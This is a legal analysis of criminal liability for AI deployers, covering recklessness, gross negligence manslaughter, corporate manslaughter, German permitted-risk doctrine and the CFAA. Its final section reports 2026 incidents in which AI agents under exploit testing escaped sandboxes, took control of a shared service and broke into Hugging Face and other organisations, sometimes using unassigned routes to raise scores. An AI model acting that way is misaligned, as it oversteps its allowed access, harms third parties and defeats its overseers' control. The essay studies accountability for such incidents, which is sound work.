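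Leaving mistaken beliefs out of the risk assessment is less harsh than it may seem, because that assessment is only part of the jury's work. As Johnson explains, under the Code's official commentary jurors first assess the risk and any justification for it, then decide whether the defendant's disregard of the risk deserves condemnation. If a manager wrongly thought that a second program was catching the chatbot's errors, his mistake does not make the chatbot any safer, so it has no bearing on the first task. It can still show that he never consciously disregarded the danger.

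### Harm caused and harm prevented

In *Hall*, the court illustrated justification with a surgeon whose operation has a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The risk is substantial, but the surgeon is not reckless because taking it is justified.

The national service might defend its chatbot in much the same way. If, for simplicity, every harmful answer counts as one injury, the chatbot causes 100 injuries a year. Suppose that it also prevents 500, mostly by giving prompt advice to people who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment, and that the managers could cut the 100 injuries to 20 by buying a filter that checks each recommended dose against a table.

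| Option | Injuries caused | Injuries prevented | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot without the filter | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Chatbot with the filter | 20 | 500 | 480 |

The unfiltered chatbot is clearly better than no chatbot. If that is the right comparison, the risk is justified and no jury should convict the managers. But the unfiltered chatbot injures 80 more people a year than the filtered one and does no extra good. If the filter costs $400,000 a year, the managers save $5,000 for each additional injury.

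The Code does not specify which comparison a jury should make. The marginal one, which looks at what the managers gained by leaving out the filter, seems better. If jurors looked only at the overall balance, the managers of a very beneficial service could escape liability even if it needlessly injured hundreds of people. A surgeon who performs the desperate operation with dirty hands can't justify that by pointing out that the patient would have died without surgery. Similarly, with the court's truck, the value of delivering goods may justify driving, but only the trouble and expense of repairing the brakes could justify driving with failing ones.

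The marginal comparison must include accurate estimates of all the filter's drawbacks, including the good answers it would block. If the filter blocked so much sound advice that the chatbot prevented only 420 injuries, the net reduction would be 400 with or without the filter, and leaving it out would be defensible. A public health service could also defend leaving it out by showing that it had spent the $400,000 on nurses who prevented more than 80 injuries. A company that kept the money as profit would have a weaker case.

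The polio vaccine involved a similar choice. American officials went on recommending the oral vaccine for decades, although the safer injected one had been available since the 1950s. They had serious reasons, since the oral vaccine was cheaper, easier to give and better at stopping the virus from spreading. Reasonable people could disagree about when those reasons stopped being good enough. Taking a risk that turns out to be unjustified after a close comparison like this is probably not a gross deviation.

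If the dose filter would cost $5,000 per injury prevented and every competitor already used one, a jury could find leaving it out shocking. At $5 million per injury prevented, the jury would probably see the omission as a debatable budget decision at worst. The length of any delay also matters. Managers who spend two weeks testing the filter before installing it should expect about three avoidable injuries in the meantime, but the delay is sensible because a faulty filter might block urgent advice. Putting off the decision for two years would be much harder to justify.

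The benefits also have to be real. Developers usually measure a chatbot's errors before launch, but an estimate that it will prevent 500 injuries may come from a sales presentation. If Johnson is right that mistaken beliefs don't count, a manager can't justify a measured risk with a benefit he only hoped for.

Judging the managers for leaving out the filter makes causation harder to prove. Even with the filter, 20 patients would have been injured, and the defence will say that this victim might have been one of them. An 80% chance that the filter would have helped is not proof beyond reasonable doubt. But a filter that checks doses against a fixed table gives the same result every time, so if the service has kept the conversation, an expert can run the fatal answer through the filter to find out whether it would have caught the error.

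### Ford, Knoller and Tempe

Three well-known American prosecutions and near-prosecutions give some idea of how these arguments work in practice.

In August 1978, a van hit the back of a Ford Pinto in Indiana. The car's fuel tank caught fire, and all three people inside died. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. According to Just Security, they argued that executives knew the design was dangerous and disregarded the danger to save money. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

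The acquittal suggests that the bar for this kind of liability is high, as Just Security says, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Ford had built the car years earlier, before the relevant Indiana law was in force, so the trial concentrated on whether the company had recklessly failed to repair the car or warn its owners during the 41 days before the crash. Ford had already announced a recall and could argue that it was working as fast as it could. The operator of a hosted chatbot would struggle to make that argument, because it can withdraw the product in an afternoon.

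The jury in *People v. Knoller* was much less forgiving. Marjorie Knoller's two dogs had killed a neighbour after some 30 earlier incidents. She had received specific warnings that the dogs had killed livestock and would be a liability in any household. She admitted she wasn't strong enough to control them, but she still walked them through her apartment building unmuzzled, against advice.

The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, which in California can rest on an especially grave form of recklessness called implied malice. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge. The California Supreme Court then corrected the legal test, and in 2008 another judge reinstated the murder conviction and sentenced her to fifteen years to life.

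Knoller's case fits a deployer that has received repeated warnings about a particular fault and ignored a simple precaution. Muzzling a dog is roughly comparable to installing the $400,000 filter. The case is much less useful against a deployer with a low rate of scattered errors. As Johnson notes, the California court required more than awareness, treating a high probability of causing death as the objective component of implied malice. Thirty incidents with two dogs could establish that probability, but one harmful answer in 100,000 almost certainly could not.

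The closest case to AI deployment is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, one night in March 2018 when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her. The backup driver was supposed to be watching but was looking at a streaming video. A year later the prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

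According to Just Security, the decision illustrates how hard it is to hold the creators of autonomous technology liable unless the harm was clearly foreseeable or they disregarded known risks. But the risk was probably not that hard to foresee. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which anyone who has driven in a city knows people do. A manager who knew about this gap and approved tests on public roads would have known of a dangerous type of situation, not just a general error rate. However, the Board published its finding eight months after the prosecutor made her decision, and no court has ruled on what Uber's managers knew or whether relying on a backup driver was reasonable.

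The backup driver was also an obvious person for prosecutors to charge. The medical chatbot has nobody in that position, so a prosecutor would have to charge the managers, the organisation, or no one.

The verdicts are consistent with jurors treating recklessness as ignoring a warning about a specific danger, though there are too few cases to draw firm conclusions. Knoller had been warned about these two dogs. Hall had received safety training, but no one had told him to slow down that afternoon. A manager who rejects a written recommendation to install a filter is closer to Knoller than to Hall.

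### Whether to write the risk assessment down

A company that expects some of its chatbot's answers to cause harm has to decide whether to write down its reasoning. If it already has a test report showing the risk, a written assessment adds little to the proof that it knew.

The assessment can contribute much more on justification. If jurors are to judge the managers by what they knew at the time, the managers need to show that they had good evidence at launch that the chatbot would prevent 500 injuries. An expert's testimony at trial that it did prevent them would not be enough. A dated document that sets out the evidence may be the only convincing way to show what the managers knew.

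Whether the assessment protects the managers depends on how it treats the alternatives. If it records only 100 expected injuries and 500 prevented ones, it shows that they compared the system's total harms and benefits but never considered the marginal effect of adding a precaution. If it mentions the filter and rejects it to save $400,000, it is close to an admission of recklessness. If it explains that the filter blocked too many urgent answers in a trial, and sets a date for testing an improved version, it is probably the best evidence the defence could have.

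Even careful reasoning can look bad to a jury. In the most notorious document of the Pinto affair, Ford valued a human life at about $200,000 and concluded that a safety improvement costing $11 a vehicle was not worthwhile. Ford prepared the analysis for the federal safety regulator, and it covered fuel leaks in rollovers, not the Pinto's rear-end collisions. People have still cited it ever since as proof that the company let its customers burn to save money. Regulators routinely make such calculations, but an assessment that compares the injuries the chatbot causes with those it prevents will be easier to defend than one that compares the injuries it causes with revenue.

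Some companies might ask their lawyers to prepare the assessment in the hope of keeping it confidential. But a defendant generally can't rely on the favourable parts of confidential legal advice in court while withholding the rest.

Managers face the greatest legal risk when they have an assessment and don't act on it. If the safety team recommends the filter in January and again in June, and the managers still haven't replied when a patient dies in September, the file contains two warnings about a specific fault and names the precaution that would have prevented the death. The managers would have faced less legal risk without the assessment, and less still if they had installed the filter in January.

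## Negligence and gross negligence

Negligence requires no awareness of a risk. A clinic manager who never wondered whether a medical chatbot might get a dose wrong cannot be reckless, but is negligent if a reasonable manager would have wondered and checked. Negligence may be enough for an injured patient to win compensation, but a criminal conviction requires a gross departure from reasonable care. In England, the Court of Appeal upheld convictions in *Misra & Anor, R v* (2004) after the trial judge had told the jury that even very serious mistakes are "nowhere near enough" for manslaughter.

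A manager who has read the failure rate can still be negligent. Under the Model Penal Code, proof of a more serious mental state also satisfies a requirement of negligence, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the manager was unaware of the risk. The English test for gross negligence is objective, and awareness of the risk tends to make the manager's position worse. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* quotes a ruling that a reckless defendant "may well be the more readily found to be grossly negligent". Prosecutors may prefer a negligence charge when they doubt that jurors will agree on what the defendant was thinking.

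A manager who knew the system's error rate can hardly claim that an error was unforeseeable. The trial is then mostly about the standard of care, meaning what a competent deployer would have done about errors it expected.

### What a careful deployer would have done

English courts compare skilled workers, such as doctors and electricians, with a competent person doing the same job. A doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts is not negligent merely because other doctors disagree. A trainee must meet the same standard as anyone else doing the job, although poor training can count in the trainee's favour when the jury decides whether the negligence was gross.

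Operators of medical chatbots can point to much less settled practice, so a court would have to assemble a standard from regulations, technical norms, competitors' practices and expert evidence. Sachoulidou expects the EU's AI Act to produce many more rules of this kind, and thinks expectations should depend on each person's role in building, monitoring or using the system. She also reports a concern that companies help write the technical norms and may keep them cheap to meet.

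Managers will want to compare the chatbot with people. Suppose the national health service's telephone nurses give seriously harmful dosing advice once in 20,000 calls, five times as often as the chatbot. That is a good reason to launch the chatbot, but it doesn't show that the managers took enough care if they launched it without a dose filter. Software can easily check every figure against a table in a fraction of a second, which nobody expects of a nurse.

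### Gross negligence manslaughter

The modern English offence of gross negligence manslaughter comes from *R v Adomako*, a 1994 House of Lords case. During an eye operation, the tube carrying oxygen to the patient came loose. John Adomako, the anaesthetist, missed obvious signs that the patient had stopped breathing, and the patient died. The Lords upheld his conviction. The prosecution had to prove that he owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that it was bad enough for the jury to judge it criminal. Lord Mackay admitted that this test was somewhat circular, since jurors decide whether the conduct is a crime by asking whether it is bad enough to be one.

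In *Misra*, two junior doctors argued that the offence of gross negligence manslaughter was too vague to be fair and required no guilty mind. They had failed to treat an infection that their patient, Sean Phillips, developed after a knee operation, although his temperature, pulse and blood pressure were plainly abnormal. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments, because jurors routinely answer equally open questions, such as whether somebody drove dangerously, and because gross negligence itself supplies the fault that a serious crime needs. The court also confirmed that the risk must be one of death, and that a risk of serious injury isn't enough.

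Later judgments add that the danger to life must have been both "serious and obvious" to a reasonable observer when the defendant broke the duty. Honey Rose, an optometrist, failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and missed signs of the fluid on his brain that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2017. A competent examination would have revealed that his life was in danger, but the court refused to take into account what Rose would have learned from one. The CPS quotes the rule that an obvious risk is "not one which might become apparent on further investigation".

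This ruling helps deployers that skip their tests. If nobody tested the chatbot on infant doses, a prosecutor cannot rely on what a test would have shown, even if skipping it was inexcusable. This protection is probably incomplete. According to *Appeal court quashes conviction of optometrist Honey Rose* (2017), from the optometrists' professional association AOP, the court remarked that some cases might involve "wilful blindness" to a serious and obvious risk of death. The CPS also thinks that a failure to act can still be enough after clear warnings.

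The cases most similar to the chatbot example involve takeaway food. In December 2016 Megan Lee, aged 15, ordered a meal online, and her friend typed "nuts, prawns" in the comments box. The food contained peanut protein, and Megan died. The restaurant's manager had read the comment. The owner, Mohammed Kuddus, cooked part of the meal without knowing about the comment, and he had no proper system for handling allergies. A jury convicted both men of manslaughter.

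The Court of Appeal quashed Kuddus's conviction in *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019). The defence had argued that Megan herself was not at serious risk, because her doctors thought her allergy was mild. The judges rejected this argument because the relevant risk was to the class of people to whom Kuddus owed the duty, in this case customers with nut allergies. But he had never learned that one of them had placed an order, and foreseeing "only a chance that the risk of death might arise" was not enough.

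### A death after a wrong dose

If a patient of the national service died after taking a dose that the chatbot recommended, a jury might well decide that the service had breached its duty of care to patients by launching without the filter. The prosecution would find it harder to prove that the risk of death was serious. If one harmful answer in 1,000 is fatal, each conversation carries a one in 100 million chance of death, and English courts have distinguished a serious risk from remote possibilities that nobody can eliminate.

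A prosecutor might reply that *Kuddus* is about the risk to a class. Across 10 million conversations, the chance that somebody dies is about 10% a year, which is far from remote. But peanuts are dangerous to any allergic customer who eats them, so the Court of Appeal did not have to decide whether tiny risks to millions of people add up to a serious one. Its phrase "for members of that class" suggests, if anything, that the test is the danger to each member.

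Like Kuddus, the managers also know nothing about the individual patient. A mother may type her baby's age, weight and diagnosis, but only the chatbot receives them, so no one corresponds to the restaurant manager who had read the order and could still be convicted.

The managers would be in much more legal danger if they had learned that the chatbot multiplies infants' doses of one heart drug by ten, and that parents ask about the drug every week. The risk to those infants is present and clear, even if no one knows which infant will be next. This is closer to the case of Mohammed Zaman, another restaurant owner, whose customer died from peanuts in a curry. Gough Square Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the judge attributed the use of peanut-based ingredients to cost-cutting. A customer at another of Zaman's restaurants had already had a severe reaction, and Zaman had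 not improved his systems. He received six years in prison.

Causation may be easier to prove for a wrong dose than for false reassurance. If the chatbot tells a man having a heart attack to rest at home, jurors must be sure that prompt treatment would have saved him. In *R v Broughton* (2020), an expert said a young woman would have had a 90% chance of survival with timely medical help, and the Court of Appeal held that this was not enough. The University of Oxford's *Causation in homicide* (2024) argues that this approach makes it very difficult to prosecute anyone for failing to help a person at risk of dying.

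### The Corporate Manslaughter Act

Gross negligence manslaughter is hard to apply to organisations, partly because prosecutors cannot add together the failings of several people. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The way senior management runs those activities must be a substantial element in the breach. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation.

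No individual manager has to be guilty of manslaughter. The Act also doesn't repeat the requirement that a reasonable person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death. If the organisation broke health and safety law, jurors must consider how great a risk of death this created, but only as one factor in deciding whether the breach was gross. That would help a prosecutor whose case rests on scattered errors.

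If the board rejected the dose filter to save money, that decision would clearly count as senior management's. If a product team left the filter out without telling anyone above it, the company could argue that senior management did not play a substantial part. The prosecution would answer that letting a product team launch medical software unsupervised was itself a failure by senior management.

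The national service might have a further defence that a private clinic would not, because the Act excludes public authorities' decisions on matters of public policy, including how to allocate public resources. The service's managers could say that spending the money on nurses was a decision of this kind.

Prosecutors have had little success against large health organisations. The first trial of an NHS trust under the Act collapsed in 2016, when the judge ruled there was no case to answer. In 2025 a jury acquitted another trust of corporate manslaughter over the death of a psychiatric patient but convicted it of a health and safety offence. The main penalty under the Act is an unlimited fine, and prosecutors cannot charge individuals as accomplices.

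### When negligence identifies nobody

Giannini and Kwik (2023) argue that AI causes a more general problem for this area of law. In *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, a *Criminal Law Forum* article mainly about self-driving cars, they describe "negligence failures", in which the usual components of negligence (risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness) do not identify anyone a court could fairly hold liable.

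Some scholars give several reasons why negligence can be hard to prove when an AI system causes harm. Even the designers of a learning system often cannot predict or explain what it does, so a defendant can say that no reasonable person would have foreseen the accident. People may know only that something could go wrong, which is true of every machine. A human supervisor may have no real control, because people who watch a reliable system stop paying attention and then have only seconds to react. And a crash may result from small lapses by data labellers, programmers, quality controllers and directors, none of which looked dangerous alone.

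Unpredictability is a weaker excuse for a deployer that has measured how often its AI system makes errors. A doctor can know that a drug damages the liver in one patient in 10,000 without knowing how it does so, and a manager can learn a system's error rate from a test report without understanding neural networks. A measured rate of dosing errors is also a specific risk rather than a generic one. Measuring errors does much less to address the problems of inattentive supervisors and scattered lapses.

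Giannini and Kwik assess repairs from three countries. Singapore's reviewers considered new negligence offences and a duty of precaution modelled on workplace safety law. France has exempted drivers from liability while an automated system is properly in control, provided they stay ready to take over. The Law Commissions in Britain proposed a similar immunity, along with safety duties for the company behind the vehicle and penalties for hiding safety information from regulators. (Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, based largely on their work.)

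All three approaches try to draw a clear line between liability and immunity. Giannini and Kwik warn that immunity gives drivers little protection if they lose it by failing to retake control faster than a human can. They also recommend compulsory training and licences for users, so that nobody can plead ignorance of a system's limits. These ideas suit cars better than medical chatbots, since a patient has no controls to take over and no reason to train. The penalties for hiding information would be easier to apply to chatbots, because they depend on what a company's staff did at work rather than on their connection to a distant injury.

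### Foreseeing the type of error but not its form

A negligence standard must specify how precisely the defendant should have been able to foresee the harm. For a self-driving car, Giannini and Kwik distinguish foreseeing that it might kill a particular family, that it might hit a pedestrian, and that something might go wrong. The middle level, the type of accident, seems sensible, because requiring foresight of a particular family's death would acquit almost everyone, while requiring only a vague sense that something might go wrong would make every owner of a machine negligent.

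Case law supports this. Phillips died of toxic shock syndrome, which is so rare that, according to the Court of Appeal, missing the diagnosis might not have been negligent. The prosecution relied instead on the doctors' failure to see that he was seriously ill and needed urgent treatment. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a civil case, workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords held that it was enough for liability that burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

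Managers who expected the chatbot to give wrong doses should therefore not escape liability just because it did so in a way nobody had imagined, such as by misreading a decimal comma in a foreign prescription. But the result depends on how broadly one describes the type of danger. If the chatbot persuaded a depressed patient to stop taking an antidepressant, the defence would call this a different danger, while the prosecution would call both errors harmful medical advice.

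A reasonable test is whether the precautions the managers should have taken against the foreseen danger would also have prevented this harm. The dose filter would catch a wrong dose however the chatbot arrived at it, but it would not protect the patient who gave up the antidepressant. The same test helps with an example that Giannini and Kwik take from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in which a pet robot learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. A manufacturer can foresee that a robot free to change its way of moving may hit a child at speed, and a simple speed limit would have reduced the danger. Matthias, however, suggested that one could see the collision as nobody's fault.

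### Permitted risk in German law

Under the German doctrine of permitted risk, courts do not attribute a harm to someone who stayed within the level of danger that society accepts for a useful activity. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit and pays attention knows that a child may run out from behind a parked car. If that happens and the child dies, the driver has physically caused the death but is not guilty of negligent killing.

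Sachoulidou, drawing on a leading German commentary, describes permitted risk as a limit on the duty of care. Victims must tolerate the minimum danger that remains after proper precautions, but only while there is good reason to trust those precautions. For the national service, the doctrine could cover the 20 injuries a year that would happen even with the dose filter, but not the 80 that the filter would have prevented.

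The doctrine also handles the problem of carmakers and vaccines more neatly than the Model Penal Code does. Many German scholars place permitted risk in the outward part of the offence, so a court can clear a careful person before considering what that person knew. On this view, officials who properly recommended the oral polio vaccine would not be guilty of injuring anyone, even though they were practically certain that it would paralyse some people.

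Sachoulidou suggests that manufacturers should have to keep monitoring AI systems after selling them. A German case about leather spray shows how much this can matter. In the early 1980s the manufacturer received reports that customers were struggling to breathe after using the spray, some with fluid on their lungs. Its managers added warnings but decided against a recall because tests had not identified a harmful ingredient. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld their convictions for causing bodily injury, although nobody had established which substance was responsible. A deployer that keeps receiving injury reports would therefore be unwise to wait for its engineers to explain the errors before acting.

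Speed limits, driving tests and vehicle inspections largely establish how much danger society accepts from cars. It is harder to say how much it accepts from AI. Sachoulidou wrote in 2024 that neither AI systems nor their risks were yet normal enough for lawmakers to set the threshold of acceptable risk accurately. Chatbots have since become common, but widespread use of a product does not show that people have agreed how often it may injure them.

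### Punishing people for what they didn't notice

Some theorists would abolish criminal negligence. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse argue in *Crime and Culpability* that people deserve punishment for the risks they choose to take, and that someone who does not notice a risk has not chosen to take it. Threatening people with punishment also seems pointless when they are unaware of the danger. And an objective standard can punish people who were too inexperienced or slow-witted to do better.

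The usual reply, which owes much to the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is that people are at fault for failing to think if they had the ability and a fair opportunity to do so. Distraction is a weak excuse for a surgeon who forgets to count the swabs before closing a wound. The threat of punishment can also give people a reason to adopt checklists and tests before they have any particular danger in mind.

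The Law Commission's 1996 report *Legislating the Criminal Code* proposed an offence of "killing by gross carelessness" that would have covered only people capable of appreciating the risk. This would have answered the objection that negligence standards punish people who could not have done better, but Parliament never enacted it.

The argument against punishing people for risks they did not notice is strongest when the defendant is the manager of a small clinic who bought a popular chatbot and had no idea that it could make up a dose. It is weak when the defendant is a company that employs people to look for such problems, and it does not apply to managers who had read the failure rate, because they did notice the risk. Abolishing negligence offences would also give companies another reason not to test their systems.

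### Harm to data, property and reputation

Most negligence offences protect life and health. In Germany, section 15 of the Criminal Code limits punishment to intentional conduct unless a provision expressly covers negligence. Such provisions exist for killing and bodily injury, but not for ordinary property damage, deleting data or defamation. England's main negligence offence is narrower still, because it applies only if the victim dies.

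| Harm caused by negligence | England | Germany | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Gross negligence manslaughter | Negligent killing | Negligent homicide |
| Injury | No general offence | Negligent bodily injury | Only with a deadly weapon |
| Damage to property | No general offence | No general offence | Only by fire, explosives or other dangerous means |
| Lost data or a false accusation | No general offence | No general offence | No general offence |

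Exceptions include causing serious injury by careless driving in England and negligently starting a fire in Germany. European regulators can also fine companies for careless handling of personal data, but these fines are usually administrative penalties, not convictions.

If an AI agent wiped a company's accounts because its deployer had been grossly careless, a prosecutor in any of these systems would therefore usually have to prove at least recklessness. Legislatures have had sensible reasons for this. A court can order compensation for lost files, whereas a death can't be undone, and few people want to criminalise carelessly breaking a neighbour's window. Those reasons are less persuasive when one badly supervised agent could delete the records of thousands of businesses in an afternoon.

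## Hacking law and the AI agent intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The break-ins exposed data and the victims lost time and money, but nobody was injured, so the main negligence offences can't apply. A prosecutor would need a hacking statute instead, which in the United States usually means the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

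### The break-ins

OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could attack software. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the test, ExploitGym, gave them 898 real software flaws to turn into working attacks. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to be sealed off from the internet, but in July they got out. Over about two and a half days, some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would raise their scores, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it.

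Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

Anthropic blamed its three intrusions on a configuration mistake that had left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that there was no connection. By late September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth intrusion, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). By then, outside researchers had also traced two May attacks, on the coding platform RubyGems and a German wiki, to OpenAI's agents. Meta and Google made similar disclosures about their own models. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin,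 2026) reports that later revelations about OpenAI involved Australian government websites.

### Warnings before July

On 11 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, sixteen researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, published a paper about ExploitGym. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, by the software developer Voss (2026), highlights two of its results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 210 tasks, but the researchers counted only 120, because in the other 90 the model had used a different flaw from the one it was given. When the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's normal safety filters on, the filters blocked every attempted attack.

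Voss goes too far in concluding that OpenAI had predicted the July attack. The paper showed that these agents often reach a goal by a route nobody assigned, as GPT-5.5 did in 43% of its successes. But taking an unassigned route inside a test environment is different from leaving that environment to attack a third party, and how often agents do the first is weak evidence of how often they do the second. A manager who had read the paper would have had good reason to worry about an escape, but no estimate of how likely one was.

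OpenAI ran the July test without filters. The test was meant to find out the most that the models could do, and filters that blocked every attempt would have prevented that. The result about filters is therefore weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks. It is more useful to compare the sandbox OpenAI used with a better one that was monitored more closely. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has since introduced more isolated test environments and extra monitoring, so these were probably feasible in July, though that doesn't prove anyone saw the need for them then.

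The most serious evidence concerns events inside the test. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a timeline by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that later sued OpenAI. LASST based the timeline largely on technical reports by OpenAI and METR, a research organisation. According to the timeline, agents had reached the internet by 26 May through a software service they shared, and they took control of that service on 26 June. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

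A prosecutor would want to know why OpenAI took the service offline. If the staff had discovered that agents were getting out, whoever approved the restart knew of a specific danger that had already occurred. If they thought they were fixing an ordinary technical fault, the restart would show much less about their state of mind. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face, only after the attack, that it had lost control.

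The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape in the preceding weeks. The difference between the two verbs matters in criminal law because staff who ignored a sign had noticed it and may have been reckless, while staff who missed it were at most negligent. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Establishing what anybody knew in July would require the dates of those incidents and of their discovery, and calculating a rate would require the number of tests.

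### The mental elements of the CFAA

Section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", as quoted by Lawfare, a legal news and analysis site, and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Practically any machine connected to the internet is protected, including Hugging Face's. The agents entered Hugging Face's computers without permission and obtained data, so the conduct the offence requires seems to have occurred. A prosecutor would still have to find a person who intended the access.

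Section 1030(a)(5) contains three further offences concerning damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

| Offence | Mental state for getting in | Mental state for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intention | No damage required |
| (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | No access required, but the defendant must knowingly cause the transmission of code or commands | Intention |
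| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intention | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Intention | None |

Intentional damage is the only one of the four offences that does not require access. One could argue that OpenAI knowingly caused the transmission of commands by starting the agents. But nobody has suggested that its staff wanted to damage Hugging Face's systems or were certain that damage would result.

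Reckless damage looks like a better fit for a company that took a chance with a dangerous test, but recklessness is enough only for the damage. The defendant must also have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation. A man who breaks into an office to read a file and recklessly crashes the server meets both requirements. If he instead leaves his car on a hill with the handbrake off and it rolls through the office wall, he may have been just as reckless about the server, but he hasn't intentionally entered the office.

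Even (a)(5)(C), which requires no mental state for the damage, requires intentional access. Proof of recklessness about the consequences, however strong, therefore can't make up for a missing intention to gain access.

The Act's history supports this reading. An earlier version covered people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally", and the Senate committee responsible said it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access.

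This change also makes it difficult to base a charge on a known error rate. Suppose a company runs a million agent tests a year and one in 100,000 ends in a break-in. It should expect about ten break-ins a year, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. On the aggregate view, its managers know that their agents will break into somebody's computer. But the aggregate view is a theory of knowledge, and Congress deliberately replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" for access. A court could still interpret "intentionally" to include results that the defendant foresaw as practically certain, much as English judges do with murder. It would then have to explain why a year of testing is the right unit and why Congress made the change.

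### The Morris worm

People who think OpenAI should face charges often mention Robert Morris. In November 1988 Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to show how poor the network's security was, and he tried to make the program harmless. It was supposed to check whether each machine already had a copy and, if so, usually not install another.

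Morris worried that administrators would defeat the program by making their machines falsely answer yes, so he had it install another copy every seventh time it received that answer. He badly underestimated how often the program would query machines, and copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and research centres slowed down or crashed. A friend helped him send anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late for most people.

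In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction. He argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access, but the court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of just over $10,000.

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, cite the case to support charging an AI company, because the program spread and did damage without further direction from Morris. The decision does show that a person can be guilty of entering a computer he has never heard of, through software he no longer controls. An agent's independence therefore does not always protect the people who started it.

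But Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines. His project would have failed if the program had stayed on the first computer, whereas OpenAI's test would have gone well if no agent had left the sandbox. Morris's one-in-seven rule is a closer parallel to a known error rate, since he chose a rate of duplication and misjudged its effect on a large scale. But that mistake concerned the damage, which the court did not require him to have intended.

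Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which the court allowed a CFAA claim to proceed against a carmaker whose software update had caused damage. Here too, the defendant had chosen to access those particular computers, in its customers' cars, and only the damage was unintended.

### Whether prosecutors could charge the companies

In Cohen and colleagues' theory, OpenAI consciously disregarded a known risk when it told highly capable models to exploit software flaws, disabled their safeguards and left them a restricted link to the outside world. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor interviewed in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), also thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

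The theory is plausible as an account of recklessness but much weaker as an account of the offence of reckless damage, because it doesn't identify an intentional access. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's staff intended access when they told the agents to break into things, but they meant the agents to attack practice targets that OpenAI had every right to attack. The law can sometimes transfer a guilty intention from the expected victim to the actual one, as when a gunman misses his enemy and hits a bystander. There is no guilty intention to transfer here, because it isn't wrong to intend to break into one's own test system.

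Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. The department's charging policy supports his view. Prosecutors must be able to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI's staff could not have known those facts if they did not know that their agents were inside Hugging Face. The department could change this internal guidance without Congress, but the Act would still contain the word "intentionally".

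Anthropic's case comes closer to intentional access than OpenAI's does. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the models in some of the tests were told that they were in a simulation, and a model that found a way out could reasonably have treated what it found there as part of the exercise. An engineer who runs such a test may want the model to break into whatever it finds, believing that everything within reach is simulated. That engineer is still like a locksmith who picks the lock of the wrong house after misreading the address, and the mistaken belief would probably rule out a charge under the Justice Department's policy.

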